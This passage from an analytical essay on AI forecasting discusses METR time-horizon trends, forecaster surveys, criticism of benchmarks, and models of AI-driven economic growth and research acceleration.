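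The forecasts from this version and from METR's exponential stay close together until about July 2026, so results from before then could hardly distinguish them. Ge and colleagues also note that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they tested the models on the same data they used to fit them. Even so, as they suggest, a smooth exponential may be made up of separate advances, in which case its continuation depends on discoveries that can't be predicted from the curve.

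Progress is also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) says that the newest models fail relatively few of its tasks. With so few failures, it is hard to tell how far a model's ability exceeds the test. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. If the 3-hour estimate for GPT-5 was exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anything from about 1.3 to 8 months. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The slower rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is better established, because those models still failed plenty of the tasks.

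### How recent forecasts fared

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best model's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. An 80% time horizon is shorter than a 50% one because the model has to succeed more reliably. The best model measured so far had reached 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

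On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. This exceeded the public's forecast for December, and the experts' forecast was only 10% higher. Panellists had expected the time horizon to double in about seven months, close to the long-run trend. The doubling came within three weeks of the survey's start, though METR's publication date made it look more sudden than it was.

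The same experts were much more cautious about later years. Asked when a model would have an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours, the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two answers imply that the time horizon would double about every three years after 2026. Nothing in METR's record up to then suggested such a fivefold slowdown. At a seven-month doubling time, Mythos's successors would reach 8 hours in early 2027. Some experts may have expected a bottleneck, though, and medians from separate questions need not form a consistent path.

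Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Before METR published its result, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used a correlation between measures to estimate that Mythos would have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR measured about 16 hours and 3.1 hours. Todd had warned that a single result ahead of the trend might be a fluke. It might also mean that Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, or had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring forward a later gain.

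These two forecasts concern one model and one test, so they are weak evidence of anyone's general accuracy. They show how forecasting a trend differs from forecasting the next data point. The panel sensibly extended the old doubling time, but its forecast immediately fell behind because a single release can deliver several months of progress.

### From test tasks to real work

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for language models, thinks the alarm over Mythos was excessive. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that nobody has shown what the curve looks like at 95% or 99% success. METR's formula can be used to estimate those time horizons roughly. Mythos's horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80% imply a β of about 0.85, which gives a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and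 about four minutes at 99%.

These last figures extend the formula well beyond the usual range, so they are only illustrative. Still, Marcus is right that a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean a manager can safely hand over two days of work. His objection concerns the level of ability more than the pace. If β stays the same, time horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so the half-hour horizon at 95% doubles whenever the 16-hour horizon does.

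Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is stronger because it also concerns growth. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own workplaces, he finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's results suggest. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam attributes these differences to the tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real jobs are messier.

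His evidence probably shows that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is now. It is less conclusive about the trend, because four months is short and staff may give better models harder and vaguer tasks. If they do, success at work could rise slowly even while the models improve quickly. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a job unsupervised should give these workplace figures more weight than any benchmark.

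People can reach opposite conclusions about the same forecast if they use different measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI research speeding up until AI far surpassed humans. Naam finds that OpenAI's models fell far behind the scenario on real tasks. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress is several months ahead of it, based on how much AI already speeds up research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Both could be right, because Naam looks at the length of tasks and Zvi looks at the speed of research.

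### From capability to economic growth

People can expect rapid progress in AI but only modest economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about 2030. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in capability but only 2.5% annual growth in American GDP. That is above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%.

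The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in capabilities has already begun. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more.

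Moll and Imas advise people to forecast the level of income first and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that expands tenfold in that time grows by 16.6% a year. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, it must average 6.1% over the other ten for the economy to double. At 16.6%, income would rise 100-fold in 30 years. According to Vox's *How AI could explode the economy*, that is about how much richer a typical American is today than people were before economic growth began.

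This exercise makes double-digit growth sound less ordinary, but it can't rule it out. A person from 1700 would have found a 100-fold rise absurd too. Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. In the earlier production equation, with capital's share at 0.3, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and they could build more machines.

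They therefore rest their case on five assumptions that double-digit growth requires:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, so that jobs or goods it can't handle don't become bottlenecks.
- Firms invest to produce the extra output and find buyers for it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

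Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions makes explosive growth look too unlikely, because the conditions aren't independent. An AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work quickly. If each condition had a 70% chance, multiplying would give only a 17% chance that all five hold.

Bottlenecks are the most important of these obstacles. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by economist Charles Jones, calls them "weak links" and notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and AI does a share s of that work for free. Workers can then move to the remaining work, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all work would double output, and automating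 90% would raise it tenfold.

Over 15 years, these correspond to Moll and Imas's growth rates of 4.7% and 16.6%. In this simple model, double-digit growth requires AI to take over most work, not just the parts that are easiest to automate. Less automation would be needed if people can replace a scarce service with a cheap automated one, and more would be needed if physical limits such as land and energy hold back growth.

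*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence for the years up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. Moll and Imas note that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so even within Amodei's own company, his figure is at the extreme end of the scenarios modeled for this decade.

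### What current abilities leave out

Some very low estimates of AI's impact assume that future AI will do the same tasks as present AI, only better. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) criticizes a well-known example by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In Acemoglu's calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks by value, and automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. If costs there fall by 15%, productivity on those tasks rises by about 17.6%, and total productivity rises by about 0.8% over ten years.

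The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on which tasks it includes. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automating 80% of those were worthwhile, the same formula would give 8.4%, over ten times as much. Both shares could rise a lot within ten years, since models keep gaining abilities and falling prices make more uses worthwhile.

Erdil's history makes the first of these increases plausible. In an influential 2013 paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could do only what programmers could specify in explicit rules. A few years later, economists were describing AI as a machine for making predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Each description fit the AI of its time but left out much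 of what AI could do later.

Erdil accepts that extending trends works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he prefers to ask how hard the task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He estimates that by 2030 researchers will have used about 1,000 times as much computing power to develop AI as they had by early 2025. He spreads the chance of finding algorithms as good as the brain's evenly over each remaining factor of ten in computing power, up to the most that evolution could have used. There are at least 15 such factors, and a 1,000-fold increase covers three, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that shortcuts that need less computing power should raise it again.

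The method's weak point is the even spread, which reflects ignorance rather than any measurement. The method is still useful because it allows for abilities that no current benchmark measures. The panel's experts also expect such abilities to arrive, but more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

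### Which past should forecasters use?

Sceptics of explosive growth usually start with the recent economic history of rich countries. Jones notes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. If none of them permanently raised the rate, another general-purpose technology might not either. But Jones also thinks that AI could break this pattern if it automates intelligence itself.

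Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, warns against relying on a single precedent. Many writers cite electrification, whose benefits came late but were large. He thinks they should give equal weight to the post-war boom, which brought rapid productivity growth without radically new technology, and to the computer boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. Forecasters who use only electrification or only computing will expect a delay before the gains arrive, but the first precedent suggests decades of gains and the second about ten good years. The known cases don't strongly favour either pattern.

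Those who expect an explosion look much further back. Vox reports that David Roodman studied the world economy from 10,000 BCE onwards and found faster-than-exponential growth, meaning the growth rate has risen over time. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that farming and then industry each brought much faster growth, so an acceleration of this size would be "something of a historical norm." He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year.

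The long record is good evidence that growth need not stay at 2%, but two accelerations in about 12,000 years are very weak evidence about the chance of another in the next fifteen. Neither was sudden, and even steam barely affected British growth for decades. In countries catching up with richer ones, factories, roads and power stations have multiplied at double-digit rates, but those countries could copy existing technology. Even with that advantage, no country has sustained growth of 20% to 30%.

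In IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over a vastly shorter period. The Industrial Revolution, the largest precedent, suggests that such a large change is possible, but the claim about speed has to rest on evidence about AI.

*The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) presents a theory of how economic growth could change suddenly after a long stable period. Oded Galor, an economist who studies growth over the whole of human history, thinks AI could bring a third transformation after the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. In his model, diminishing returns keep AI capability and general technological knowledge growing at the same rate, so productivity growth stays stable even as the level of AI capability rises. Once that level crosses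 a threshold, AI can innovate without people, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates indefinitely.

A simplified example shows why forecasters would get no warning from productivity figures. Suppose capability stands at 50, the threshold is 100, and both capability and knowledge grow by 2% a year. The economy would reach the threshold after 35 years. Growth would be 2% in every year before that, so someone who extended the trend each year would be right for 35 years and then badly wrong.

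Galor's account explains how impressive AI could coexist with ordinary productivity figures, but a theory in which AI has small effects would explain this too. Galor's account would become testable if someone specified the threshold in advance and measured how close AI was to it. His equal growth rates also require a measure of capability with a meaningful percentage growth rate. METR's time horizons can't be that measure, because they have been more than tripling each year while productivity grows by about 2%. The ECI can't be either, because it has no true zero.

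### When AI does the research

Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and computers, helped inventors but could not carry out research by themselves. Bloom and colleagues found a long decline in American research productivity of nearly 5% a year, which meant that growth depended on adding ever more researchers. AI could increase research effort much faster than universities can train people.

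Suppose AI raised effective research effort tenfold in ten years. If research productivity kept falling by 5% a year, productivity would end at about 60% of its starting level, and technology would advance about six times as fast as before. That estimate is probably too high, since faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner. But it shows why the historical record, from a time when the number of human researchers grew slowly, may be a poor guide to the pace of progress with AI.

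The best available evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which had deep access to the company's internal data. Zvi quotes its main conclusions from November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. With less certainty, it attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up.

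The result surprised some close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In data from public models alone, Mythos looks like a single jump and the pace is otherwise unchanged. The faster trend becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

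A doubling of the pace is large, but it isn't yet the runaway process that Galor and *AI 2027* describe. That process requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. A single measured doubling is consistent with either runaway or fading acceleration. If the second doubling of research speed took half as long as the first, and the third half as long as the second, the pace would explode. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, progress would stay faster than in the past but accelerate less and less.

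Research on software is also unusually easy to speed up, because a computer can run and score many experiments in a day. By contrast, suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in clinical trials. If AI made everything except the trials instant, the drug would still take eight years, and the field would move only a quarter faster. Research done by AI may therefore make past rates of progress a poor guide to future progress in AI well before it does so in medicine, construction or energy.
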